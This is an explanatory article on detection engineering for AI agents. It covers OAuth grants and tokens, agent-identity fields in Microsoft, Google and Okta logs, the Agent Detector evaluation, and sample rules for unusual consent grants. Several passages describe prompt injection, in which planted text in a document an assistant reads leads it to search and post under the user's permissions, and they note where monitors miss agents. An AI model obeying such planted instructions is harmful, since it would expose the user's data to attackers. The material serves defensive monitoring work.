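# Detection engineering for AI agents: alerts on OAuth grants, data access and activity across systems

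## How detection rules, OAuth grants and AI agents work

Detection engineering is the branch of computer security that covers writing, testing and maintaining detection rules. A detection rule is a stored condition that software applies to log events, the time-stamped records that computer systems keep of what happens in them. When events meet the condition, the rule produces an alert, a record for an analyst or a program to examine. In larger organisations, a team called the security operations centre (SOC) receives and investigates the alerts.

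AI agents have given these teams a new kind of activity to watch. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) counts software as an AI agent if it reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a file system, a browser or a network service. A script of a few dozen lines can meet this definition, but a chatbot that only answers questions does not.

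An employee might ask her AI assistant to brief her project team before a meeting. The assistant reads the calendar entry, opens the linked document, searches the company's files for related material and posts a summary to a chat channel. Agrawal (2026), in *The Legacy OAuth Detection Model Doesn't Survive AI Agents*, describes a nearly identical case in which one prompt leads to five requests to three services. This is difficult for the SOC, he points out, because the linked document might contain instructions planted by an attacker. If the model followed them (an attack known as prompt injection), the assistant would search and post under the same permissions as usual.

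### How an application gets access

Those permissions usually come from OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on someone's account without learning the password. IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, illustrates it with a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. The customer signs in at a server that the photo site trusts, and that server gives the printing service a credential of its own. If the employee's calendar and files are in Google Workspace, Google's package of office services for companies, her assistant gets access like this:

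1. The assistant sends her browser to Google with a list of the scopes it wants. A scope is a named permission; "drive.readonly", for instance, lets an application read files in Google Drive but not change them.
2. She signs in, with a second factor if the company requires one, and sees a consent screen with the application's name and the scopes. She approves. This is the OAuth grant.
3. Google sends the browser back to the assistant with a one-time code, and the assistant exchanges the code for an access token and usually a refresh token as well.
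4. The assistant attaches the access token to every request it makes to Google's programming interfaces (APIs), whether to read the calendar entry, fetch the document or search the files.
5. When the access token expires, the assistant presents the refresh token and receives a new one. The employee need not be at her desk.
6. Access lasts until she or an administrator revokes the grant.

The chat channel belongs to a different service, so posting there takes another grant, with its own token and its own log.

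After the employee signs in and consents, Google no longer checks her password or second factor. It checks only that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the request. The token is usually a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, so a thief who copies one from the assistant's vendor can read her files from his own computer. *Safeguarding Salesforce* (Rapid7, 2025) makes this point about the Salesloft Drift thefts, in which attackers used stolen tokens to open customer records at many companies without needing to steal passwords or defeat multi-factor authentication. *OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (Lodderstedt, 2025) lists two remedies for stolen access tokens. A sender-constrained token works only with a cryptographic key that the application keeps, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. An audience-restricted token works at only one service, which limits the damage,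 but a thief can still use it there.

OAuth also allows access without a user. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lets an application act either on behalf of a person or on its own behalf. An application acting on its own behalf proves its identity with its own credentials and receives a token directly. A company might run an agent this way to index every shared file overnight. When the meeting assistant does something odd, the SOC can call the employee and compare the activity with her baseline, meaning her past behaviour. If the indexing agent does something odd, the SOC can only check the agent's own history and ask the team that runs it.

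### Where the Model Context Protocol fits

Many assistants reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. The assistant connects to MCP servers, small programs that each offer it tools such as "search files" or "post message". A server may run on the employee's laptop or on the internet. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's software kits and over 950 servers in the directory for its assistant, Claude. Automated build systems download such kits repeatedly, so the download count is a poor guide to the number of users, but the protocol is clearly in wide use.

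MCP uses OAuth for authorization. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a protected remote server refuses an assistant that contacts it without a token and directs it to the right authorization server. The assistant then opens the user's browser, and the steps above follow. In Agrawal's example, a user connects Claude to Gmail, and Google logs an ordinary grant to an application that belongs to Anthropic.

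Anyone who relies on OAuth grants to find agents can miss some of them. Authorization is optional in MCP. A server that runs as a local process takes its credentials from the computer's settings, perhaps a key that the employee pasted in months ago, and starting it produces no consent screen. The specification also forbids a server from passing the assistant's token to anyone else. A server that fetches files from Google therefore needs a separate credential for Google, and Google's log may show the name of the server's developer where an analyst expected the assistant's.

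Agents also make some odd-looking grants routine. If an assistant lacks a scope it needs, under the specification it requests a new token that covers the old scopes plus the missing ones, so an application whose permissions widen over several weeks may be working as designed. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, also expects refresh tokens to matter more, because agents can keep working long after the user's last instruction. Anthropic now lets an administrator authorize a connection once for the whole company. Employees then inherit it through their group membership without setting anything up, so a team that counts individual consents can badly underestimate how many people have an agent connected.

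### From log line to alert

A grant log records that someone permitted access, and an activity log records what the application then did with it. Google's OAuth log holds some of both. When the employee consents, Google writes an "authorize" event with her name, the application's name and client ID, and the scopes. Each later request can produce an "activity" event. Google's *OAuth Token Audit Activity Events* lists fields for the API method and the response size in bytes, but none for the file, so the SOC has to check Drive's own log to learn which document the assistant opened. Activity events are available only in certain Enterprise, Education and Cloud Identity editions, according to Google's *OAuth log events*, so in other editions the OAuth log shows the consent but not the requests that follow.

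Agrawal argues that the grant log has lost much of its value, because permission to read Drive looks the same there whether the recipient is ChatGPT or a program for signing PDFs. That is slightly overstated, since the names and client IDs differ. His employer, Material Security, also sells a product that reads activity logs. But Google's list of fields supports his main point, since none of them shows whether an application is an agent. The scope gave a fair idea of what the signing program would read, but it sets only an upper limit on what an agent will read.

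Now follow a single event. At 9.42 the assistant opens the linked document, and Google writes a log line. The company's central log platform collects the line and sorts its contents into named fields, so that "user" means the same thing in an event from Google as in one from the chat service. This is the stored record. Every few minutes the platform runs its rules over the new records. One document is of no interest to any of them. Suppose, though, that the assistant goes on to make 400 more requests to Drive before ten o'clock. A rule to catch that might have these parts (the numbers are only for illustration):

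| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Log source | Google's OAuth log, activity events |
| Condition | More than 300 requests to Drive by an application on the company's list of AI tools |
| Time window | 10 minutes |
| Grouping | A separate count for each pair of user and application |
| Severity | Medium |
| Exceptions | The legal department's approved document-review tool |
| Response note | Find the files in the Drive log; ask the user what she requested; contact details for the administrator who can revoke the grant |

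If the count for the employee and her assistant passes 300 within a time window, the platform creates an alert, and an analyst reviews it alongside the response note.

The parts of a detection rule differ little from one product to another. Microsoft describes its scheduled rules as queries that run at regular intervals over a set period of past data and raise an alert when the results pass a threshold. SigmaHQ designed a common format, Sigma, so that analysts can share rules for any type of log.

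Each part can also cause problems. Log events often arrive late, and a rule that runs every five minutes and searches exactly five minutes of data can miss them. Elastic's *Common rule settings*, part of the manual for a widely used log platform, recommends that consecutive searches overlap by at least one minute. Grouping discards detail. In Elastic's threshold rules, only the fields used for grouping keep their values, so the example alert would name the user and the application and little else. Exceptions are riskier. The one in the table silences alerts about the legal department's tool, even if a thief is using that tool's token.

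A rule can also stop working without anyone noticing. Elastic's *Detection rule concepts* explains that a rule runs with the permissions of whoever last edited it. If that person lacks permission to read the logs the rule searches, the rule may stop producing alerts, which looks the same to an analyst as a period with no suspicious activity.

An alert's severity indicates how quickly the analyst should act. Elastic uses four levels. Low alerts are for events of interest that are not usually incidents in themselves. Medium alerts require investigation, high alerts require immediate investigation, and critical alerts mean that a security incident has very probably happened.

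Security teams judge a rule by how well its alerts match the activity that needs a response. A true positive is an alert on activity that needed a response. A false positive is an alert on activity that didn't, such as 400 file requests that the employee had asked for. A false negative is activity that needed a response but raised no alert. Precision is the share of a rule's alerts that are true positives, and it tends to be low when cases that need a response are rare among the events examined. Recall is the share of those cases that raise an alert.

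### Known traces and unusual behaviour

A rule's condition can describe something known to be bad or something unusual. An indicator of compromise usually means a trace of a known attack, such as a network address, the fingerprint of a malicious file or the client ID of a malicious application. A behavioural indicator is a pattern of unusual activity, such as an assistant reading 400 files when it normally reads five.

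*Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023) applies the term to both and ranks them by how hard they are for an attacker to change, a scale known as the Pyramid of Pain. File fingerprints, at the bottom, produce practically no false positives, but an attacker can evade them by recompiling the program. IP addresses and domain names take somewhat more effort to replace. The attacker's methods, at the top, are very hard to change, but harmless activity often resembles them. Indicators therefore become less precise as they get harder to change, although Paine notes that the exact relationship still needs research.

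For OAuth applications, the known-bad approach works quickly once somebody has published the details. In April 2026 the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed an incident that began with the compromise of another firm's AI tool, which had access to Google Workspace. Vercel published an indicator, and Agrawal's company searched for it across its own customers. Such a search comes too late for the first victims. It also cannot show whether anything was taken, because the tool had legitimate users and a match shows only that a company was exposed. When an attacker uses tokens stolen from a widely used application, that application's client ID is already on the approved list. The attacker's network address may be the only known-bad indicator, and the attacker can change it in minutes.

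Behavioural indicators can catch previously unseen attacks, even when the user, application and token are all legitimate. Agrawal suggests several for agents, including bursts of reading across unrelated files and access outside the user's normal range. Another is a chain in which the agent reads a document, searches for terms from it and then reads what it finds. The meeting assistant does much the same every morning, so a rule built on this chain alone would overwhelm the SOC with false positives. An attacker who takes only five files a day could also stay within the assistant's baseline and raise no alert.

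Context helps with some of this. In Paine's example, a remote-administration tool is unremarkable when support staff use it during working hours but suspicious when someone outside the support team runs it at night. Paine also recommends combining indicators, since two weak ones together can justify more confidence than either alone. A burst of file reads by the meeting assistant means little by itself, but it deserves prompt investigation if it comes from a network address the assistant has never used before and is followed by a post to a channel with outside members. Combining indicators helps less when one harmless cause can explain both, as when the assistant's vendor moves to new servers the same week it releases a feature that reads more files.

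## Telling an AI agent's actions from a person's in the logs

Suppose the example rule fires, and the alert names the employee, her meeting assistant and 400 file requests. The analyst now has to work out who or what was responsible, which is known as attribution. A log line often settles part of this and leaves the rest open, so it helps to ask four separate questions:

1. Which account acted?
2. Which application acted for that account?
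3. Did a language model choose the action, or did a person or a fixed piece of code?
4. Who or what gave the instruction?

When a document in an employee's Google Drive is opened, there are three possible explanations. She may have opened it in her browser, her AI assistant may have opened it while preparing a briefing, or a thief may have downloaded it with a stolen copy of the assistant's token.

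| | Employee clicks | Assistant acts for her | Thief uses the assistant's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| Application | Drive, in a browser | The assistant | The assistant |
| What chose the action | The employee | Usually the model | The thief or his script |
| Source of the instruction | The employee | The employee, or text planted in something the assistant read | The thief |

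Google's logs contain the information for only the top two rows. The account is the same in every column. The application distinguishes the click from the other two cases, but it is the same for the assistant and the thief. To tell those two apart, an analyst needs other clues, such as the network address or the user-agent string, a short label that a program sends with each request to identify itself. Neither is conclusive, because a thief can copy the string and rent a server from the cloud provider that the assistant's vendor uses.

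It is even harder to tell whether the model chose an action. An assistant may fetch the calendar at 8:30 every morning because a programmer scheduled the request, and that request looks the same as one the model chose. Browser activity doesn't prove that a person acted either, because an agent that operates an employee's signed-in browser uses the employee's session.

Four kinds of log each hold part of the answer. (SaaS, or software as a service, means applications that a vendor runs and customers reach over the internet.)

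| Log | What it usually records | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Sign-ins and new tokens, with the account and application; sometimes an agent label | What the application did with the token |
| SaaS application | The action, the file or message, the account and often the application | Whether a model chose the action, and the prompt |
| Endpoint (laptop or server) | Processes, network connections and sometimes name lookups | The contents of encrypted requests; agents in a vendor's cloud |
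| Agent platform | Runs, steps or tool calls; sometimes prompts and approvals | Agents built elsewhere; a stolen token in use outside the platform |

### Microsoft's agent identities

Microsoft now gives some agents their own identities in Entra, its directory and sign-in service. Each identity represents one running instance of an agent and is based on a template called a blueprint. An agent that has to act as a user can also have a user account. Events in Entra's audit log include an "agentType" field, and Microsoft says any value other than "notAgentic" indicates that an agent was involved. The events also include the blueprint's ID, so an analyst who finds one misbehaving instance can search for others from the same blueprint.

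An agent may sign in with a user's permissions or with its own, so its sign-ins can appear in any of Entra's four sign-in logs. The log of requests to Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for mail, files and the directory, does not separate agents from other applications and users. Microsoft recommends joining it to the sign-in logs to tell them apart.

Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, works through a join of this kind. In his scenario, an agent acting for his own account emails an outsider with the subject "Here is your invoice". Three records describe the event:

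- The Exchange mail record holds the agent's ID, the user's address, the recipient, the subject and a network address that belongs to Microsoft.
- The Graph record has the same token ID and request ID. It shows the request to send mail and the network address it really came from.
- The sign-in record has the same token ID again. It adds the agent's name, "Agent001", and its scopes.

An analyst who looked only at the Exchange record would have had the wrong network address. Even with all three records, Microsoft provides no field that directly shows the agent was acting for a person. Graeber infers it from two values in the sign-in record. The agent type indicates an agent identity, and the subject type is "notAgentic" because the subject is the human user. If the agent had used its own user account, the subject type would have been "agentIDuser". A rule that discards every event containing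 "notAgentic" would therefore discard the activity of agents acting for people.

The joined records clearly identify the account and application, but they don't show that a model chose to send the email. The user-agent string belongs to PowerShell, a scripting tool, and any script with the agent's credentials would produce the same records. The records also contain no prompt, so the instruction could have come from the user or from something the agent had read.

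### What Defender covers

Microsoft's detection product, Defender XDR, collects more about the agents it supports. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) lists agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Foundry and Copilot Agent Builder, agents from other companies built with Microsoft's Agent 365 development kit, and some agents that run locally on devices. Defender can inspect each tool call by a Copilot Studio agent before the agent runs it. A separate setting lets Defender keep snippets of the prompts, which can help an analyst work out who gave the instruction.

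Defender's event tables can also help with that question. One of them, CloudAppEvents, holds verdicts on prompt injection and other unsafe prompts, according to a post on Microsoft's community site. A verdict can show that the text looked malicious, but the analyst still has to find out where the text came from.

Coverage depends on what the company has bought and switched on. Scalzi says the features may require the Agent 365 add-on or the E7 licence that includes it. For the inventory of Copilot Studio agents, Microsoft's *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)* lists a combination of two other licences as an alternative, and says the company must also opt in to preview features. Protection for local agents supports four coding tools: Claude Code, Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and the GitHub Copilot app. In November 2026 it was available only in Defender's Beta channel,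 and Scalzi warns readers to try it on a few devices first.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is not on Defender's list, because Microsoft operates it and the customer did not build it. Its activity goes to a different audit log, Purview, whose records a company can bring into its central log platform through a separate connector. A third-party assistant that its vendor registered as an ordinary application would presumably appear in Entra as "notAgentic", the value for standard applications. The agent label is therefore good evidence of an agent identity, but a missing label does little to rule one out.

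Elastic Security Labs' *Azure AD Graph Activity Logs* reports that customers could not get a record of requests to Microsoft's older directory interface until early 2026, although common attack tools use that interface. An analyst investigating a 2025 incident may therefore find no record of these requests, however well the company had configured its logging.

### Google and Okta

Google's closest equivalent covers flows, automations that employees build in Workspace Studio without writing code. Google gives each flow its own OAuth client ID, with only the scopes its task needs, so the ID identifies exactly which application acted. Google's *Workspace Studio log events* lists fields for the agent's ID and name, whether an agent performed the action, and whether a user approved it. The log also distinguishes test runs, which the user starts by hand, from runs that an event triggered automatically.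 Most logs record less about the source of an instruction. However, the approval field is either "True" or blank, and a blank doesn't show whether approval was required.

Since August 2026, entries in the Drive and Gmail logs have also included the flow's identifier and owner, according to Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026). This applies only to newly created flows, so entries from older ones still lack these details. Administrators can choose whether colleagues see an action under the flow's name or the owner's. The log's actor field contains the owner's address, so a rule that counts emails per actor will add the flow's emails to the owner's unless it also reads the agent fields.

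When Gemini, Google's own assistant, reads a user's mail for her, the Gmail log records the access with the client type "API" and names Gemini as the application (Google, 2025). In April 2026, Google extended the field for the acting application to more of its logs (Google, 2026). These log entries do not identify a third-party assistant as an agent. The field for the agent's product currently supports only Workspace Studio flows, and Google plans to add others.

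Okta, a company that manages sign-ins for other businesses, can find grants to AI agents through a plugin in browsers that the employer manages. Okta's *Assess AI agents that have privileged OAuth scopes* warns that the person listed for a grant was signed in to the browser when it happened and may not be the person who made it. The data arrives once a day, after an initial wait of up to two days, which is too slow to catch a theft in progress.

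Auth0, Okta's sign-in service for software developers, logs an agent's ID when it issues or renews a token for a client that the customer has linked to that agent. The log entry describes the issuing of the token, so if a thief then presents the token to another service, the evidence will be in that service's log.

### Endpoints and agent platforms

On a laptop, the analyst can see the program itself. Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool for Windows, records new processes and network connections. It can also record DNS queries, which look up the network address for a service's name, and the process that made each one. Canale and Soulis suggest a rule that flags a process when it looks up a model provider's address and then starts a shell (a program that runs commands), but they did not test it.

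Process records can be accurate but misleading. Canale and Soulis used an AI coding agent to run their own experiments. Their detector attributed a test program's MCP server to that agent, which had in fact started it, and they had to change the set-up to break the link. In another scan, two AI tools showed up as active because their background services were running, whether or not anyone was using them.

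A company that hosts its agents in the cloud depends on what the host records. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a service, in preview, that monitors agents on Google's own runtime for malicious programs and scripts. Other detectors search audit logs for attempts to copy data out. The monitoring process can take up to a minute to start, so it could miss the beginning of a short job. It stores nothing unless it finds an incident, so an analyst needs another source to see what an agent ran when there was no finding.

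### The behavioural-twin argument

Most of these records depend on some kind of label, such as an agent ID or a client ID. An employee's home-made agent may have no such label, and the obvious alternative is to recognise it by its behaviour. Canale and Soulis argue that behaviour alone is not enough. Their argument runs as follows:

1. What a detector can observe about a program *p* has two parts, behaviour β(*p*) and identity ι(*p*). Identity consists of the strings that name a piece of software or a service, such as a publisher, a host name or an address range. Everything else is behaviour, including which processes start which others and the number, timing and volume of connections.
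2. An agent *a* can have a behavioural twin, a program *b* that is not an agent but for which β(*a*) = β(*b*) and ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*). To make one, take an agent that keeps a connection to a model provider and passes commands to a shell, and connect it to a public catalogue of software packages instead.
3. A detector *f* that uses only behaviour must treat the two alike, so *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). Either it misses the agent or it raises a false positive on the twin.
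4. The twins differ in the service they talk to, so a detector that can identify the service can separate them.

The division between behaviour and identity in step 1 is partly a matter of choice. Canale and Soulis count "python.exe" as behaviour, because it shows what kind of process is running, and a package name on the command line as identity. A different division would hardly affect the simple rules they test, which use only the process tree and the presence of connections.

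Step 2 is where the argument can fail. Anyone can write a program that leaves the same records as an agent, but a security team cares about the ordinary software on its own laptops, and how closely that resembles an agent depends on the detail in the records. Records of processes and connections look very similar for both. For example, installing a package with npm, a standard tool for JavaScript programmers, downloads files over an encrypted connection and can run shell commands. Finer timing could separate them, because a model streams its answer in small pieces and an agent runs its next command soon after the answer ends. Canale and Soulis accept this and cite traffic analysis that identified which agent had produced a recording of network traffic, with an F1 score of 0.866 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). That approach needs a capture point on the network and trained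 models, and they leave a stronger behavioural detector for later work.

Step 3 follows from the definitions. Step 4 holds only if the detector can identify the service, which may be difficult because an agent may reach its model through a relay with an innocuous name, or run a model on the laptop and make no outside connection. Identifying the service is also not enough, since chat programs contact the same providers as agents. Canale and Soulis therefore look for a process that both contacts a model and acts on the machine. Even that doesn't prove that the model chose the action. A backup script that uses a model to summarise its log, then runs the same three commands every night, would meet both conditions.

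Tool-call records help more than finer timing. A log that holds the model's response, the tool call in it and the command that followed distinguishes an agent from an ordinary script, because a script produces no model response. Defender gets content from its four supported coding tools through interfaces that their vendors expose. Home-made agents, which are the hardest to find, may not offer such an interface, so their logs can still be indistinguishable from a script's.

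Tool calls don't show who gave the instruction, since an agent that follows instructions planted in a document still makes genuine tool calls. They are more useful for detecting a stolen token. If a thief uses the assistant's token from his own computer, his requests appear in Drive's log with no matching tool calls in the vendor's records, provided the vendor keeps such records and will share them.

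### Agent Detector and its evaluation

Canale and Soulis built an open-source Windows program, Agent Detector, on this principle. In normal use it takes a snapshot of the machine after each logon and then every hour. It reports a probable agent when a process is connected to a known model service and has started a shell. It also searches configuration files, installed software and the history of programs run.

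The tests of Agent Detector ran on one laptop. The 12 synthetic agents were short programs. Every few seconds, most of them contacted a real model provider with an invalid key, received a refusal and passed a harmless command to a shell. The tests also included three AI components that were not agents in themselves: a program that loads a library for running models, an MCP server on its own and a client without tools. Of the nine benign workloads, three ran the same scripts as three of the agents but contacted non-AI services. Five were ordinary programming tasks, and the last was a script with a setting that had caused an earlier version of Agent Detector to give a wrong result.

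For comparison, they ran a list of known program names and two behavioural rules. One rule flagged any script interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and a shell beneath it. The other flagged any process with the same two features. They repeated everything five times and counted a program as flagged if the detector caught it in most runs. With an ordinary user's rights, the results were:

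| Detector | Agents flagged (of 12) | AI components flagged (of 3) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.00 |
| Behavioural rule, interpreters only | 9 | 1 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Behavioural rule, any process | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the npm installation. They missed an agent that used a local model and another that drove a browser without starting a shell. The interpreter rule also missed an agent whose interpreter file had been renamed. In a second set of five runs, with administrator rights, Agent Detector caught 11 of the 12 agents.

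Agent Detector's perfect score comes from favourable conditions, because each scan took place within seconds of the agent's start. This timing matters a great deal for the many providers whose model services share network addresses with unrelated websites. Agent Detector identifies those services from the DNS cache, where Windows keeps recent lookups for only a short time. Canale and Soulis kept agents connected to four such providers for six minutes and scanned every 15 seconds. The detector could usually identify the service for only one to five minutes, and in one of the three trials with OpenAI it never could. An hourly scan would miss most long connections of this kind. Anthropic publishes an address range reserved for its service, so connections to that range remain identifiable for as long as they last.

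Agents that connect only now and then are also hard to catch. One synthetic agent connected to its provider every ten seconds and closed each connection after five. Agent Detector reported it in 15 of 40 scans made at random moments while the agent was working, and detected the connection and a shell together in only four scans. In separate tests, Agent Detector missed an agent that finished its five-second run before the scan, one that used a relay written into its code, and one inside a Linux virtual machine on the laptop.

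The bench is too small to rank the detectors, because their 95% confidence intervals for precision overlap: 0.39 to 0.91 for the interpreter rule and 0.74 to 1.00 for Agent Detector. Precision also depends on how many twins the experimenters included. Without the three twins, the interpreter rule would have had nine true positives and one false positive, for a precision of 0.90. If it had also flagged three more twins, its precision would have fallen to 0.56. The mix of agents and twins on a real company's laptops is different, and nobody has measured it.

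The five repetitions add little independent evidence because they used the same programs on the same machine with nearly the same timing. The agent that connected intermittently appeared in three of the five ordinary runs and none of the five administrator runs, a difference caused by the timing of the scans. Canale and Soulis had also corrected Agent Detector after it failed on five of these programs, so for those five the final result shows only that the corrections worked.

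A deeper limitation for the twin argument is that no model chose any actions in these tests. The synthetic agents and their twins ran the same scripts, so they were bound to behave alike, and the experiment cannot show how closely a real agent's behaviour resembles ordinary automation. Canale and Soulis propose to measure this by recording real agents on a fixed set of tasks.

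## Alerts on unusual OAuth grants

An application that reads company mail or files through OAuth usually needs someone's consent first. The consent event therefore identifies the application before it has read anything, whether or not any log labels it as an agent. Most consents are harmless, however, so the team has to decide which ones are unusual enough to examine. A grant can be unusual in at least six ways:

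| Why the grant is unusual | What the SOC compares it with | A harmless case |
|---|---|---|
| The application is new to the organisation | Everyone's past grants | The design team tries a new diagram tool |
| The application is new to this user | The user's own past grants | An employee connects the assistant her colleagues already use |
| The scopes are broader than those of similar applications | Grants to applications of the same kind | A backup service asks to read every file because it copies every file |
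| The publisher is unverified | The platform's record of publishers | The company's own developers register an internal tool |
| An administrator gave it | The list of administrators | The IT department installs a calendar add-on for all staff |
| It came just after a suspicious sign-in | The sign-in log | A sales manager connects a travel application from an airport abroad |

In consent phishing, an attacker registers an application and tricks an employee into approving it. The resulting grant is often unusual in several of these ways. But an attacker who has taken over an employee's account could connect a popular mail program from a verified publisher, and then only the sign-in would look unusual.

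Company policy also affects which grants are unusual. *Entra tenant does not allow users to consent to non-verified applications*, a check published by Prowler, tests whether users can approve applications freely or are restricted, for instance to verified publishers or low-impact scopes. Under a restrictive policy, a grant to an unverified publisher would normally need an administrator's approval. Agents that run without a signed-in user always need it, because Microsoft allows only administrators to grant the permissions they use. Administrator grants will therefore become more common as companies deploy their own agents.

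### What counts as new

The simplest published rule, *End User Consent* (Bercik and Morowczynski, 2022), is a Sigma rule that fires whenever someone other than an administrator consents to an application, regardless of earlier consents. If 2,000 employees each connected three applications a year, it would produce about 16 low-severity alerts a day. *End User Consent Blocked* (Bercik and Morowczynski, 2022) is narrower and fires when Microsoft's risk check stops a consent. The check has already prevented that grant, but the alert can reveal a phishing campaign that is still reaching other employees.

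Most other rules use first-seen logic. They compare each event with earlier ones and raise an alert only if it contains something new. Whoever writes the rule has to choose what must be new and how far back to search.

Elastic's *M365 Identity OAuth Illicit Consent Grant by Rare Client and User* (2025) triggers only when the combination of user and application is new. Azure Sentinel's *OAuth application consent to high-risk permission scope*, a query for Microsoft's log platform, matches only when nobody in the organisation has approved the application before. If 300 employees adopt an assistant over a few months, Elastic's rule can produce 300 alerts, while the Azure Sentinel query would return only the first consent.

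The organisation-wide test can miss attacks through applications that somebody already uses. In the ConsentFix attack, an attacker steals the one-time code from a sign-in and exchanges it for tokens. Elastic's *Entra ID OAuth Authorization Code Grant for Unusual User, App, and Resource* (2025) covers cases where the code belongs to one of Microsoft's own developer tools. Publisher checks don't help here because Microsoft is the publisher, and the organisation-wide test would probably miss the attack because the company's developers have likely used the tool for years. The rule fires on a new combination of user, tool and target service, so it could still fire when an accountant appears to use a developer tool for the first time.

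The published windows range from a week to three months:

| Rule | What must be new | Window | Sensitive scopes required? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercik and Morowczynski | Nothing | None | No | Low |
| Elastic, for Microsoft 365 | Pair of user and application | 10 days | No | Medium |
| Elastic, for Entra ID | Pair of user and application | 7 days | No | Medium |
| Azure Sentinel, first query | Application | 90 days | Yes | None |
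| Azure Sentinel, second query | Application | 30 days | Yes | None |

The third row is Elastic's *Entra ID Illicit Consent Grant via Registered Application*, and the last is Azure Sentinel's *OAuth consent to high-risk permission by a new or rarely seen application*. The Azure Sentinel entries have no severity because they are hunting queries, which analysts run when they want to search for signs of an attack. Palo Alto Networks' consent alert also uses 30 days of history, according to *Azure application consent* (2026), and has the severity "informational".

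If the window is short, a rule soon treats old applications as new. An employee who disconnects an assistant and reconnects it two weeks later would trigger Elastic's Microsoft 365 rule twice. That rule's description gives the window as 14 days, but the setting is 10, so a team that adopts a published rule should check its settings as well as its description.

Neither of these Elastic rules checks the scopes. Elastic leaves that to the analyst and singles out the combination of "offline_access", which gives the application a refresh token, and permission to read chats or to read and change mail or files. A beta rule that detection.fyi lists under November 2026 includes such a combination in its condition. It also sorts applications by whether they belong to Microsoft, the company itself or an outsider. An assistant that works while its user is away also needs a refresh token, so the combination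 will match many legitimate agents.

### A worked rule

The rule below combines first-seen logic with a list of sensitive scopes. Its thresholds are only for illustration.

```
name:      New application with access to sensitive data
source:    consent events from Google Workspace and Microsoft Entra ID
run:       every 10 minutes, over the last 15 minutes

alert if all of these are true:
    event.action  = "consent"
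    event.outcome = "success"
    event.scopes  includes any of SENSITIVE_SCOPES
    first_consent(event.client_id, past 90 days) is under 24 hours old
    live_grants(event.client_id, last night) is under 5 users

group by:  event.client_id (one alert a day, listing every user)

severity:  medium
           high if event.user is in ADMINISTRATORS
           high if event.all_users = true

show:      users, application name, client ID, scopes,
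           publisher status, network address
```

- `event.action` and `event.outcome` select successful consents. Google names the event "authorize" and Entra names it "Consent to application", so the log platform has to translate both into one term.
- `SENSITIVE_SCOPES` is a list that the team maintains. It might start with permission to read all mail or all files, plus the two scopes that Azure Sentinel's 90-day query gives as examples, which let an application change the company directory or its administrator roles. The list will have gaps. Microsoft's own guide to investigating consents doesn't attempt a complete one, because there are thousands of permissions.
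- `first_consent` finds the earliest approval of this client ID by anyone in the past 90 days. The 24-hour allowance matters in a phishing campaign. Without it, the first victim's consent would make the application "known", and the later victims would not appear in any alert.
- `live_grants` counts the users who already have a working grant, according to an inventory taken the night before. An application that 200 employees approved last year may have no consent event in the past 90 days, and this condition stops it from counting as new.
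- `event.all_users` is true when an administrator consents on behalf of the whole company. A grant from an administrator is more serious even if it covers only her own account, because that account may reach more data.
- The `show` fields do not affect whether the rule fires. They save the analyst from having to look up the publisher and the network address.

Here are three invented grants:

| | PDF signing tool | Popular AI assistant | Lookalike of the assistant |
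|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved it | An accountant | An engineer | An IT administrator, from a link in an email |
| Scopes | Read all files | Read all mail and files | Read and change all mail, read all files |
| Earliest consent in 90 days | Today | 83 days ago | Today |
| Users with a live grant | 0 | 212 | 0 |
| Publisher | Verified | Verified | Unverified |
| Result | Medium alert | No alert | High alert |

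The alert on the PDF tool is a false positive. The tool reads only the documents the accountant wants to sign, but its developer requested access to all her files. If the developer had requested Google's per-file scope instead, the rule would not have triggered.

The assistant triggers no alert, although it can read more than the PDF tool can. This is reasonable only if somebody reviewed the assistant properly when the first employee connected it. The rule would also miss a known application that gains a new sensitive scope, which agents using MCP may do routinely. A second rule could cover this by alerting when a client ID and scope are first seen together.

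The lookalike has the assistant's name and logo but cannot have its client ID. A rule that compared names would have treated it as a known application. But its alert is high severity only because an administrator approved it. If the accountant had approved it instead, the SOC would have had two medium alerts and would have needed the publisher status and the name to tell them apart.

### Scoring scopes and publishers

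Many teams use a score to do some of that work in advance. As Agrawal describes the usual practice, tools score an application by the sensitivity of its scopes, whether its publisher is verified and how many people in the organisation use it, and compare its client ID with lists of known threats. With invented weights, the three grants might score as follows:

| Feature | Points | PDF tool | Assistant | Lookalike |
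|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can read all mail or files | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Can also change them | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New to the organisation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Unverified publisher | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Approved by an administrator | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Name of a known application, different client ID | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | 4 | 2 | 13 |

With a threshold of six points, the lookalike raises an alert and the PDF tool does not. The lookalike would still score 11 if the accountant had approved it.

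The weights are a matter of judgement, and some of the inputs are weaker evidence than they appear. Verification confirms who published an application, but it doesn't show that the application is safe or that the publisher guards its tokens well. Microsoft adds its own risk verdict to some consent events. Elastic warns that this verdict appears only when an administrator consents, that it can flag legitimate applications, and that its absence doesn't mean an application is safe.

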